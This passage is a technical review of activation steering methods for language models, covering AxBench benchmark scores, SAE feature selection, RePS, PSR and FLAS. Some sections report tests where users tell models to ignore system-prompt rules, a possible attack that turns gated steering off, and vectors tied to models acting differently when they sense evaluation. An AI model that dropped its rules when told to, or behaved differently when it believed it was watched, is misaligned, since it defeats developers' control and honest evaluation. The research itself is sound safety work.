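The other test measures steering. For each concept, the model answers ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of requests to chatbots, at 14 steering strengths. Five of the instructions are used to choose the best strength, and the other five to calculate the reported score. Five replies are weak evidence about a single concept, but 500 concepts give 2,500 scored replies per layer. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini turns each concept's description into an instruction, sometimes with worked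 examples, which is placed before the user's request.

GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge. It rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether the concept appears, whether the reply follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The score for the reply is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from their own experiments, which used the same scoring. They steered Gemma-2-9B towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The reply was rated 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. When they steered the model towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it described the sights of Beijing. That reply scored 0 because it ignored the question,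 even though it was all about China.

The harmonic mean therefore penalises a model that shows the target behaviour but no longer does its task. It doesn't measure losses in other abilities, such as arithmetic, which *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) includes in a broader set of tests.

### The scores

The table gives the main steering scores, out of a maximum of 2. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that learns small adjustments to the activations of the prompt's tokens without changing the weights. ReFT-r1 is a trained steering vector that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. Prompting is not applied at a particular layer, so its scores differ between layers of the same model only because each layer has its own list of concepts.

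| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

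Prompting and the best fine-tuning method score about the same on the smaller model, but prompting is well ahead on the larger one, mainly because its score is 50% higher there while most other methods' scores barely change. A larger model is better at following instructions, which directly helps prompting but has no obvious benefit for steering with a vector.

The SAE result is surprising because the concepts were descriptions of the features that Wu, Arora and colleagues steered with. SAEs should have had an advantage if those descriptions had accurately described what the features do. They did have one disadvantage, since they used none of the 144 training texts.

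### Why a good detector can steer badly

The methods ranked very differently in the detection test. Difference in means was among the best, averaging 0.94 over the four lists, and a linear probe (a classifier trained on the activations) did equally well. SAE features averaged about 0.70. But when Wu, Arora and colleagues steered with the probe's direction, it scored only about 0.1, lower than SAE features scored at steering.

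A detector can use anything that helps to separate two sets of texts, including information about unrelated features. Suppose that activations have two entries, that the concept adds (1, 0) when it is present, and that formality adds a varying amount of (1, 1). The first entry alone is an unreliable sign of the concept because formality changes it too. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the formality and leaves exactly the concept, so the direction (1, −1) is a perfect detector. As a steering vector it is much worse, because

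(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1)

Adding it strengthens the concept but also removes a unit of formality. If the two sets of training texts were equally formal on average, difference in means would give (1, 0), which changes only the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen use the same reasoning, borrowed from brain imaging research, to explain why they steer with the directions an SAE uses to rebuild activations rather than those it uses to detect features.

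This may explain why probes steer worse than difference in means, but difference in means also detects far better than it steers. Another possible cause is where in the text researchers record activations. A model's activations after a text has mentioned apple trees differ from its activations when it is about to mention them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares the two in three instruction-trained models and four families of tasks, and finds that activations from just before the model produces a behaviour make better steering vectors than activations from text where the behaviour is already visible. AxBench's difference in means averages over the tokens of finished texts, whereas Panickssery and colleagues recorded activations at a single answer letter in matched pairs. AxBench's low scores for difference in means therefore apply to one version of the method, which may not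 be the best.

### Training a vector to steer

ReFT-r1 learns a single direction w that has to detect and steer at once. For each token i, it computes a detection score from the activation h_i:

a_i = max(0, h_i · w)

It takes the average m of the k highest scores in the text and adds the vector at that strength:

h_i' = h_i + m w

Training then adjusts w to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the reply) + λ Σ a_i

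where the model predicts the reply with its activations changed, and the second sum covers only the tokens outside the top k. The first part of the loss rewards a direction that makes the model write the training replies. The second part, weighted by λ, penalises a direction that also responds to tokens unrelated to the concept. After training, the experimenter sets the steering strength by hand, as with any other vector.

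ReFT-r1 averaged 0.54 in the steering test, more than twice the 0.24 for difference in means, and the two did about equally well at detection. Both methods add one fixed vector per concept and learn from the same small dataset, so a large part of the weakness of difference in means on these concepts must come from averaging to find the vector rather than from using a single direction. AxBench reports average scores, which don't show whether ReFT-r1 also has fewer anti-steerable prompts.

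Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changed the training again. Their starting point is that developers have trained chat models on preferences between replies, whereas ReFT-r1 and the fine-tuning methods in AxBench only learn to predict text. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), needs two replies to the same instruction x: a normal one, y, and one with the concept, yᶜ. With the vector added, it compares how probable the model finds each of them per token:

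Δ⁺ = (β / |yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x) − (1 / |y|) log p(y | x)

Here |y| is the length of a reply in tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and is larger when the unsteered model assigns the concept reply a low probability. The loss is −log σ(Δ⁺), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If β is 1 and the average log probability per token is −2 for the concept reply and −1 for the normal one, Δ⁺ is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the two averages, the loss falls to 0.31.

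RePS adds a second loss for suppression. Instead of adding the vector, it removes whatever part of the activation points along it:

h' = h − (max(0, h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

In this condition the loss favors the normal reply over the concept reply, so the same direction has to produce the concept when added and suppress it when removed. RePS also draws a random steering strength at each training step so that the vector works at more than one strength.

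An earlier preference method, BiPO, penalises departures from the unsteered model's probabilities. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this penalty is a mistake when steering towards something the model would hardly ever do, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. BiPO vectors scored only about 0.2 in their tests. The next table compares RePS with prompting and with a vector trained by text prediction in the same set-up.

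| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | – | – |
| Vector, text prediction | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

Much of the progress since ReFT-r1 does not come from training on preferences. At both layers of Gemma-2-9B, a steering vector trained only to predict text improves on ReFT-r1 by more than RePS, which trains on preferences, improves on that vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues also trained this vector with random steering strengths, and they searched 72 training configurations for each method on the Gemma 2 models, so careful tuning probably explains a good deal of its gain. On the two Gemma 3 models, the preference loss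 adds almost nothing to the vector's score.

RePS vectors beat prompting on one of the four original lists and reach between 58 and 83 per cent of prompting's score on the other three. In the Gemma 3 models they reach a little over 80 per cent. The two Gemma 3 columns use 100 concepts and allow much longer replies, so their scores are not comparable with those for Gemma 2. *Steer Like the LLM* reports the first clear win over prompting on a 9-billion-weight model. A 2026 method that imitates a prompt's effect on the activations scores 1.120 at layer 20, against 1.075 for prompting.

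### The dispute over SAE features

SAE steering was well regarded before AxBench. In 2024 Anthropic amplified one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. Since AxBench came out, supporters of SAEs have argued that it tested badly chosen features, and that choosing better ones closes most of the gap.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows why the choice matters: Neuronpedia describes a feature by the text that activates it, which may differ from the text it produces. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature at layer 8 responds to the word "primary", but amplifying it didn't make the model write about primary things. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 was activated by text that had hardly any connection with hair, but amplifying it made the model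 write coherently about a girl's messy hair.

They therefore measure what a feature does to the output. They apply the model's output step to the feature's direction and list the 20 tokens that direction favours most. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly and record how probable the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes. Computing this output score takes one run of the model per feature. Features in the first half of the model mostly scored near zero, and high scores appeared in roughly the last third.

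On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave a steering score of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as nearly three times AxBench's figure for SAEs. But their rerun without any selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, compared with AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140, so three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 was present before they removed any features.

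Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher baseline, since they drew new instructions and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate the replies. Their averaging probably contributed too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each reply's ratings and then averages across replies, while Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the five replies. Suppose one reply has the concept but ignores the instruction, another follows the instruction but lacks the concept, and both are perfectly fluent. AxBench's method scores both replies 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it raises scores most when steering is erratic.

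Selecting features also changes the set of concepts being scored. The prompting and LoRA scores cover all 500 concepts, but the filtered SAE score covers only those whose features passed the filter. A developer who needs one of the other concepts can't steer with this method. A fair comparison would either score all methods on only the concepts that passed or give SAEs a zero for each concept that didn't.

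There is good evidence, however, that what activates a feature often differs from what it promotes. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model agent to describe both. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent of the features where both were reliable. One feature, for example, responds to cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". If an experimenter steers with it under the label "cats", the judge will give low marks for the concept even though the feature has a clear and consistent effect. The agent also chose better features for AxBench than the output score did.

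#### The 2026 rebuttal

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels altogether. They took posts from 11 question-and-answer forums on Stack Exchange, covering subjects from cooking to law. They used the tags that users had given their own posts, such as "baseball", as the concepts.

To match features with tags, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which a feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, the feature counted as predicting the tag. They compared these predictions with the real tags using a calibrated F1 score:

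F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct predictions, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The factor c corrects for how common a tag is and sets how heavily false alarms count. With the settings used, each false alarm for a tag on 1 per cent of posts counts about ten times as much as a miss. This favours high thresholds, so a feature has to be active throughout posts on the subject, not just at a passing mention.

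They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. For each pair, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions, using some of the instructions to choose the strength and the rest to score it. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, but only slightly better on the concept rating alone.

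Some of their checks support the idea that feature selection was the problem. When they steered with 100 random features and Neuronpedia's labels, they got roughly AxBench's low scores, so a more generous set-up can't explain the whole improvement. Features chosen by their procedure also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, so choosing features that track a subject closely seems to be enough to find ones that can also make the model write about it.

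The comparison with LoRA is much weaker, because they did not train LoRA on the new concepts. They took its score from AxBench, where the concepts were often obscure descriptions of features. Prompting also improved when they switched from those descriptions to Stack Exchange tags, and they suggest that the model understood the new labels better. LoRA would probably have improved for the same reason. In addition, their procedure picks the 50 subjects that suit the SAE best, whereas LoRA had to learn whatever concepts AxBench gave it.

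The methods also learned from different data. For each concept, AxBench's LoRA trained only on the 72 short replies that contained it. The SAE had already learned its features from a very large amount of unlabelled text, and the matching procedure then used a whole forum of posts tagged by people. Anyone with those posts could use them to make a difference-in-means vector or train LoRA. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the AxBench co-author Atticus Geiger argues more generally that data good enough to identify the right SAE feature is also good enough to train a better direction.

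AxBench chose a steering strength for each concept, although from only five instructions, so Jørgensen and Hansen are mistaken when they write that it applied a single strength to all features. Their method may also not carry over to other models, as they failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its published SAEs.

These results are strong evidence that SAE features can be useful for steering, but they don't show that SAEs match fine-tuning. A direct test would train LoRA, ReFT-r1 and difference in means on the same tags and posts, then score them and the SAE on every tag. It should include tags for which the SAE has no good feature, and vary the number of tagged posts. SAEs are most likely to compete well when labelled data is scarce, because they need it only to choose a feature, not to learn one.

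### The cost of a prompt

Steering might be worth using even when prompting works better, if it took much less compute. Zhengxuan Wu, AxBench's lead author, calculates in *On representation steering* (2025), a note on a Stanford University website, that the savings are small.

When a model writes a token, it consults a stored key and value (two lists of numbers) for every earlier token at every layer. An instruction in the prompt adds to this store, and the model has to consult the extra entries each time it writes a token. The instruction's share of the memory is simply its share of all the tokens in the conversation. A steering vector takes up the space of one activation and costs one addition per token. The note gives these figures for a model with about 7 billion weights and a conversation of 4,096 tokens:

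| Method | Extra memory | Extra computation per new token |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Steering vector | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| LoRA, rank 8, one layer | 0.39% | 0.003% |
| ReFT, rank 8 | 0.39% | none |

ReFT adds no computation for new tokens because it changes only the activations of the user's prompt.

The figures for the prompt's computation are rough. The note's text and table are inconsistent, and its formula counts a single attention head with 64 dimensions. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads with 128 dimensions each, and with those numbers the formula gives about 1 per cent extra computation for a 100-token prompt. The vector therefore adds far less computation than the prompt, but using it saves the developer only a percent or two of the total.

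Steering saves a larger share of computation when requests are short. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the average steering prompt is 93 tokens long. With a question of 50 tokens and an answer of 200, it would make up 27 per cent of the conversation. Serving software can avoid some of this computation by processing a fixed system prompt once and reusing the result. A developer also has to weigh the saving against the work of making, testing and storing a vector for every behaviour and every new version of the model. Saving computation is a poor reason to prefer steering for a single instruction in a long conversation.

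### Do the tasks favour prompts?

Geiger thinks researchers have been too reluctant to compare steering with the methods it would replace. Someone who wants an angry model can ask it to be angry or fine-tune it on angry text, and software can now search for a good prompt automatically. In his view, the field's most urgent task is to "establish a setting where steering is a good idea", and he knew of none when he gave the talk.

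The usual reply is that inserting a concept is a task that favors prompting. Every AxBench concept has an English description, which the prompt gives to the model and the judge then uses to check the output. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers have trained these models specifically to follow prompts. The same outside model, GPT-4o-mini, also wrote the steering prompts and training texts and rated the results, so the whole benchmark depends on how that model interprets each concept.

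This objection is weak for a developer choosing a method, who has no reason to ignore the training that makes prompts effective. It is a better objection to the general conclusion that steering adds nothing, because AxBench shows that steering is worse at things that are easy to ask for, which prompting could already do.

Results depend on the type of task. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering vectors with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B across several categories of behaviour. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and 71.3 for misaligned behaviours, while prompting scored 87.9 and 69.4. These leads of two or three points are small enough that a better prompt might remove them. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A vector can apparently strengthen a trait the model already has, but it can't easily supply what a public figure such as Marie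 Curie knew or how she would have answered.

The strongest evidence that prompts have a weakness comes from Wu, Yu and colleagues, who tested suppression. In the basic test, the model had to keep a concept out of its replies, and prompting still worked better than steering in all their models. They then took 20 rules typical of system prompts and had users tell the model to ignore those rules. The table gives the scores for following the rules, again out of 2.

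| Defence | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Prompts did worse in the larger model. Wu, Yu and colleagues think this is because a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's instructions better. A user can't counter a vector with instructions in the same way, because the vector isn't part of the text. Against long prompts filled with examples of rule-breaking, the vector did much better than a system prompt placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it.

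### Tasks on which prompts are weak

A benchmark could show whether steering is worth having by keeping some of AxBench's concepts for reference and adding tasks where we have a specific reason to expect prompts to fail.

The new tests should start with resistance to users, because steering has already done well there. They should include long conversations in which the user tries several arguments, and attackers who know that the model is steered. They should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a vector that makes the model resist every user would be useless.

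Geiger suggests another case, in which a developer has perhaps a thousand things to put in the prompt. Experimenters could give a model 10, 100 and 1,000 standing instructions, replace some of them with steering vectors, and count how many the model follows. At 93 tokens each, a thousand instructions would take 93,000 tokens, so the amount of compute would matter too. Steering could easily fail this test, because a thousand directions in the same layer would overlap and their combined effect might ruin the text.

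Some behaviours are easier to show than to describe, such as the style of a particular writer. To test these, the experimenter would provide 72 samples and no description, using the samples as examples in the prompt and as training data for LoRA and the steering vector. Degree is also hard to put into words. A test could ask for five levels of caution and measure how evenly each method spaces them. This would check the claim that a numerical steering strength gives finer control than a phrase in a prompt.

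Evaluation awareness belongs in the set because a prompt that mentions evaluation may make the model more aware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) makes steering vectors for six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights, using pairs of prompts that say the model is talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. Researchers could compare steering with these vectors to prompts that tell the model it is talking to a real user. They could also compare it to realistic prompts that never raise the question, which are the baseline steering would have to beat.

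On each task, every method should get the same examples and the same number of tuning runs, and tuning for prompting should include an automatic search for the best prompt. Researchers should also test the prompt and the vector together, because developers can use both. A vector that performs worse than a prompt when used alone could still be useful if it keeps the model following its instructions when a user would otherwise talk it out of them.

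## Learning to steer from what a prompt does inside the model

Prompting beat nearly every steering vector in AxBench, but a prompt also works by changing activations. As the model writes each token, its attention heads add information from the instruction to the residual stream. *Steer Like the LLM* (Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte, 2026) measured these changes and trained a steering method to reproduce them. The method has some of the highest scores of any steering method. Its main novelty, a steering strength that varies from token to token, seems to explain only part of that success.

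### How a prompt shifts each token

Heyman and Vandeputte put an instruction, for example to be sycophantic, before a question and let the model reply. They then gave the model the same question without the instruction, followed by the same reply word for word, and recorded the activations again. The reply is identical in both runs, so any difference at a token comes from the instruction:

Δ_i = a_i(with instruction) − a_i(without instruction)

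Most steering methods add the same vector at every token. At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, however, the instruction shifted activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The large shifts tended to come at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from the behaviour, such as just before the model agrees or disagrees with the user. The shifts were also uneven in other models and for other traits.

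The effect also varied with depth. In some layers the instruction added almost nothing beyond the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the best single layer to steer was the last one where the instruction made a large contribution, or the one right after it. These cases cover only three models, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, developers could find a good layer by measuring a prompt's effect instead of testing steering at every layer.

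### A learned direction with a gate

The method that Heyman and Vandeputte built from this observation is called prompt steering replacement (PSR). It changes an activation h to

h' = h + α λ(h) z

λ(h) = max(0, h · w + b)

The vector z is a learned direction. The function λ is a gate that computes a strength for each token from that token's own activation, using a learned vector w and a learned number b. The experimenter still sets an overall strength α by hand.

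Suppose activations have two entries, with z = (2, −1), w = (1, 0), b = −0.5 and α = 1. At the end of a sentence the activation is (1.5, 1), so the gate gives a strength of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the activation becomes (3.5, 0). In the middle of a phrase the activation is (0.6, 1), so the strength is only 0.1 and the activation becomes (0.8, 0.9). A token whose first entry is below 0.5 is not steered. Compared with the gate, constant steering at the average of the two strengths, 0.55, would be about half as strong at the end of the sentence and more than five times as strong in the middle of the phrase.

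PSR can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly only if all the prompt's shifts lie along one direction and the size of each shift can be computed from the activation before steering. The assumption about size has some basis in how attention works. How much information a token receives from an instruction depends on how well its activation, after a linear transformation, matches the instruction's stored keys, and h · w measures a similar kind of match.

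The single-layer version, S-PSR, has to produce the prompt's whole effect at one layer, although a real prompt keeps acting in later layers. The all-layer version, A-PSR, jointly trains a separate direction and gate in every layer, so each layer works on activations that earlier layers have already steered.

Heyman and Vandeputte tried two training objectives. One makes the steered activations match those of the prompted model:

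activation loss = average of ‖a(steered) − a(prompted)‖² over tokens, summed over layers

The sum starts at the steered layer for S-PSR and covers every layer for A-PSR. The other loss, the likelihood loss, depends only on the output. Like the first part of ReFT-r1's loss, it rewards making the training reply probable, so the model can reach the prompted reply through internal computation that is nothing like what the prompt produces.

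The training data for a personality trait started as 1,000 replies, ten sampled for each combination of five instructions and 20 questions. Language-model judges scored each reply for the trait and for coherence, and only replies with at least half the maximum score on both were kept, so PSR learns from cases where the prompt worked.

### Comparisons with constant steering and prompting

The method did best on personality traits. The tests covered evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, with 20 new questions per trait and ten replies to each question. For each method, Heyman and Vandeputte searched for the steering strength at which the replies were as coherent as the prompted model's, and compared how strongly those replies showed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100. Every steering method in the table except difference in means was trained on the activation loss.

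| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| One layer, difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, gated (S-PSR) | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, gated (A-PSR) | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

A-PSR beat prompting on all three models. Its 12-point lead on Qwen is substantial, but it led by a point or less on the two Llama models, which is too little to mean much with 20 questions per trait.

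The gate adds 9 to 25 points when the method steers only one layer. A constant vector in every layer scores 35 to 41 points higher than a constant vector in one layer, and adding gates to it changes the score by −3, +5 and 0 points. Most of A-PSR's advantage over older vectors on this test therefore comes from steering every layer and training on the prompt's activations, both of which are also possible with constant vectors.

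One reason may be that the model itself corrects steering that is spread evenly across tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each method's activations were from the prompted ones, relative to the size of the prompt's effect, so an unsteered model scores 1 and a perfect copy of the prompted activations scores 0. Constant steering in one layer scored above 1 in that layer, meaning its activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered model's were, but below 1 in later layers. The later layers had moved much of the effect to the tokens where a prompt would have put it.

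By the same measure, A-PSR's activations from layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards were closer to those of a sycophancy prompt than were the activations from a differently worded prompt for the same trait. This is less surprising given that A-PSR trained on five wordings at once, because an average of several things is usually closer to each of them than they are to one another. We can't tell from the learned vectors how the prompt works, because A-PSR and the constant all-layer method found quite different directions in layers where both reproduced the prompt's activations well.

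Results were less consistent on formatting instructions, such as writing in lower case or using no commas. A script checks whether the model followed the instruction, so these results don't depend on a language model's judgement. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed. Methods were trained on the likelihood loss unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma-2-9B |
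|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| One layer, constant strength | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| One layer, gated | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, constant strength | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All layers, gated | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| All layers, gated, activation loss | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |

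The gate makes a large difference here in single-layer steering, probably because a formatting rule matters at only a few tokens. A rule against commas, for instance, matters mainly where the model would otherwise write one. But A-PSR beat prompting on only one of the four models, and matching activations worked worse than matching likelihoods. For several types of instruction, the activation loss hardly fell during training, which suggests that a prompt's effect does not always lie along one direction.

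Part of the gap to prompting comes from the test. Five of the 12 instruction types include a detail, such as how many sections to write, and one learned direction for "several sections" can't specify two or three. With those types excluded, A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models but trailed by 7 points on Gemma-2-9B, where its text was also less coherent.

On AxBench, A-PSR beat prompting narrowly on Gemma-2-9B and by a larger margin on Gemma-2-2B. With the activation loss, gates raised the all-layer score from 0.783 to 0.871 on the 2B model and from 1.053 to 1.120 on the 9B model. But with the likelihood loss, gates lowered the 2B model's all-layer score from 0.792 to 0.690.

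On the 2B model, A-PSR had a higher rating than prompting for expressing the concept (1.06 versus 0.72) but a lower one for answering the question (1.43 versus 1.76). Its harmonic mean was higher because prompting's concept rating was so low, but a user who wants an answer might prefer the prompted model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* also finds that A-PSR has more side effects than a prompt in broader tests.

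### Other ways to adapt to the input

Several other methods adjust the strength of the push to the input but keep the direction fixed. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) is the most similar to PSR. It takes the direction as given and trains only the formula for the strength, h · w + b without the max(0, …). The strength can therefore be negative, so the method can push one token towards the direction and another away from it, whereas a PSR gate can only push towards it or do nothing. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) builds on this method and trains a gate in every layer, because later layers can undo a change made in an earlier one. *Learning to Steer* (2025) also varies the direction. For models that accept images, it makes a separate vector for each input from two opposed prompts, then trains a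 predictor of that vector so that the prompts are no longer needed.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, change at most 100 single entries of the activations instead of adding a whole vector. Their method, AUSteer, compares each entry across a set of contrastive pairs and selects those that are most consistently higher, or most consistently lower, on the positive text. If an entry x is higher in 90 per cent of pairs, AUSteer changes it to x + 0.9αx, so a large entry moves further than a small one and an entry at zero stays there. They select entries because neighbouring ones can have opposite effects. On yes-or-no questions, the best method for steering all 128 entries of one attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat raised accuracy from 70.5 to 73.7 per cent, while steering just one entry raised it to 74.5. That entry was the best of about 32 tested, which biases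 its score upwards, but others in the same head made the model worse. On five sets of reasoning and arithmetic questions, AUSteer raised the average accuracy of Gemma-2-9B from 78.2 to 84.0 per cent. Adding a fixed amount instead of scaling each entry cut this to 82.1, so adapting to the input accounted for about a third of the gain. The main results include no prompting baseline.

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to write the steering vector from a description of the concept, so a new concept needs no new training. The network is a shortened copy of the language model. It reads the description and the main model's activations on the user's prompt, then outputs one vector, which the main model adds at every token. Training uses up to 16,000 AxBench concepts and rewards vectors that make the model write the example replies. Access to the prompt raised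 scores on concepts absent from training. On Gemma-2-2B, a version that saw only the description scored 0.373, one that also read the prompt as text scored 0.480, and the full version, which reads the activations, scored 0.608. Scores on new concepts rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training concepts, so each further gain needs many times more concepts.

Flow-based activation steering (FLAS), which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduce, moves each activation in several small steps and can change direction at each one. A learned network v takes the current activation, a time t and the description c, and returns the direction and speed of movement. With N steps, the rule is

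h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) v(h_k, t_k, c)

where the total time T acts as the steering strength. If v always returned the same vector, the steps would add up to ordinary steering. The standard version takes three steps. With only one, its score on new concepts in Gemma-2-2B falls from 1.015 to 0.837. The total movements at different tokens are also far from parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29, so FLAS varies the direction from token to token where PSR varies only the strength. This flexibility has a price, because the network must run at every token, which makes generation about 50 per cent slower on the 2B model and 40 per cent slower on the 9B.

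The next table compares the AxBench scores of the methods tested there, all for layer 20 concepts. The "Trained" columns use concepts from the training data but new questions.

| Method | 2B, trained | 2B, new | 9B, trained | 9B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | – | 1.120 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

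FLAS scores highest in every column, without having its strength tuned for each concept. On new concepts in the 9B model, however, it leads prompting by only 0.022. Jin and colleagues had to pick their own 100 new concepts because the original list is not public, and they estimate that this choice alone can move the score by almost 0.04 in the 2B model. FLAS and prompting are therefore about equal on new concepts in the larger model.

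One of their examples also shows how little the AxBench score depends on truth. They asked Gemma-2-2B why people can't see the stars in a city and steered it towards numerical references. The steered model replied that a US government agency counted 181,000 artificial lights in the night sky, and added a nonsensical claim about $1,200 of damage to the environment. The judge gave this reply full marks for answering the question and an overall score of 1.2. The prompted model gave a sensible explanation without numbers and scored 0.

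### The limits of imitation

A steering method that learns from a prompt may be unable to do anything the prompt can't. This is a serious problem for uses such as reducing evaluation awareness, where the prompt might backfire and a faithful copy of it could too. If no prompt produces the behaviour, the filter leaves no replies to learn from.

Imitating a prompt is less limiting when the prompt produces the behaviour only some of the time. Suppose a prompt works on 70 of 100 questions. PSR trains only on those 70 replies, so it may learn to produce the behaviour on the other 30. This probably explains the result on Qwen, where prompting was weakest and both all-layer methods beat it by 12 points. A developer can also set α higher than in training, which has no exact equivalent in a prompt.

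The formatting tests provide further evidence that a copied prompt does more than repeat the original. When Heyman and Vandeputte used the instruction and S-PSR together, accuracy rose in all four models. In Mistral 7B, it rose from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. However, the gain in accuracy may occur simply because the combination gives the instruction more weight, as repeating it in capital letters might.

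The likelihood loss can avoid the problem because it needs only replies that show the behaviour, which a person or another model could write. PSR would then be a trained vector with a gate rather than an imitation of a prompt, and it would be limited by its examples like any other trained method.

A gate might also make steering vulnerable to attacks through the prompt, which steering was supposed to resist. The RePS vectors that kept models to their rules had a fixed strength, which users couldn't change. A gate sets the strength from activations that depend partly on the user's text, so an attacker might find wording that turns the steering off. Heyman and Vandeputte did not test PSR against such attacks.

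### Higher averages or fewer failures

All the comparisons between these methods use average scores, so they don't show whether a gate stops anti-steerable prompts from moving the wrong way. For example, a constant vector might have a slope of 2 on 65 prompts and −1 on the other 35, for an average of 0.95. A gate that raised the positive slopes to 3 and left the negative ones alone would bring the average to 1.6, but the same 35 prompts would still move the wrong way. If the gate instead brought the negative slopes to 0 and left the positive ones at 2, no prompt would move the wrong way, but the average would be only 1.3.

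There are good reasons to doubt that PSR would remove the failures. When a direction pushes behaviour the wrong way on some prompt, a gate that can't go below zero can at best leave the prompt unsteered. A strength that can go negative could reverse the push, but only if such prompts can be identified from their unsteered activations, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

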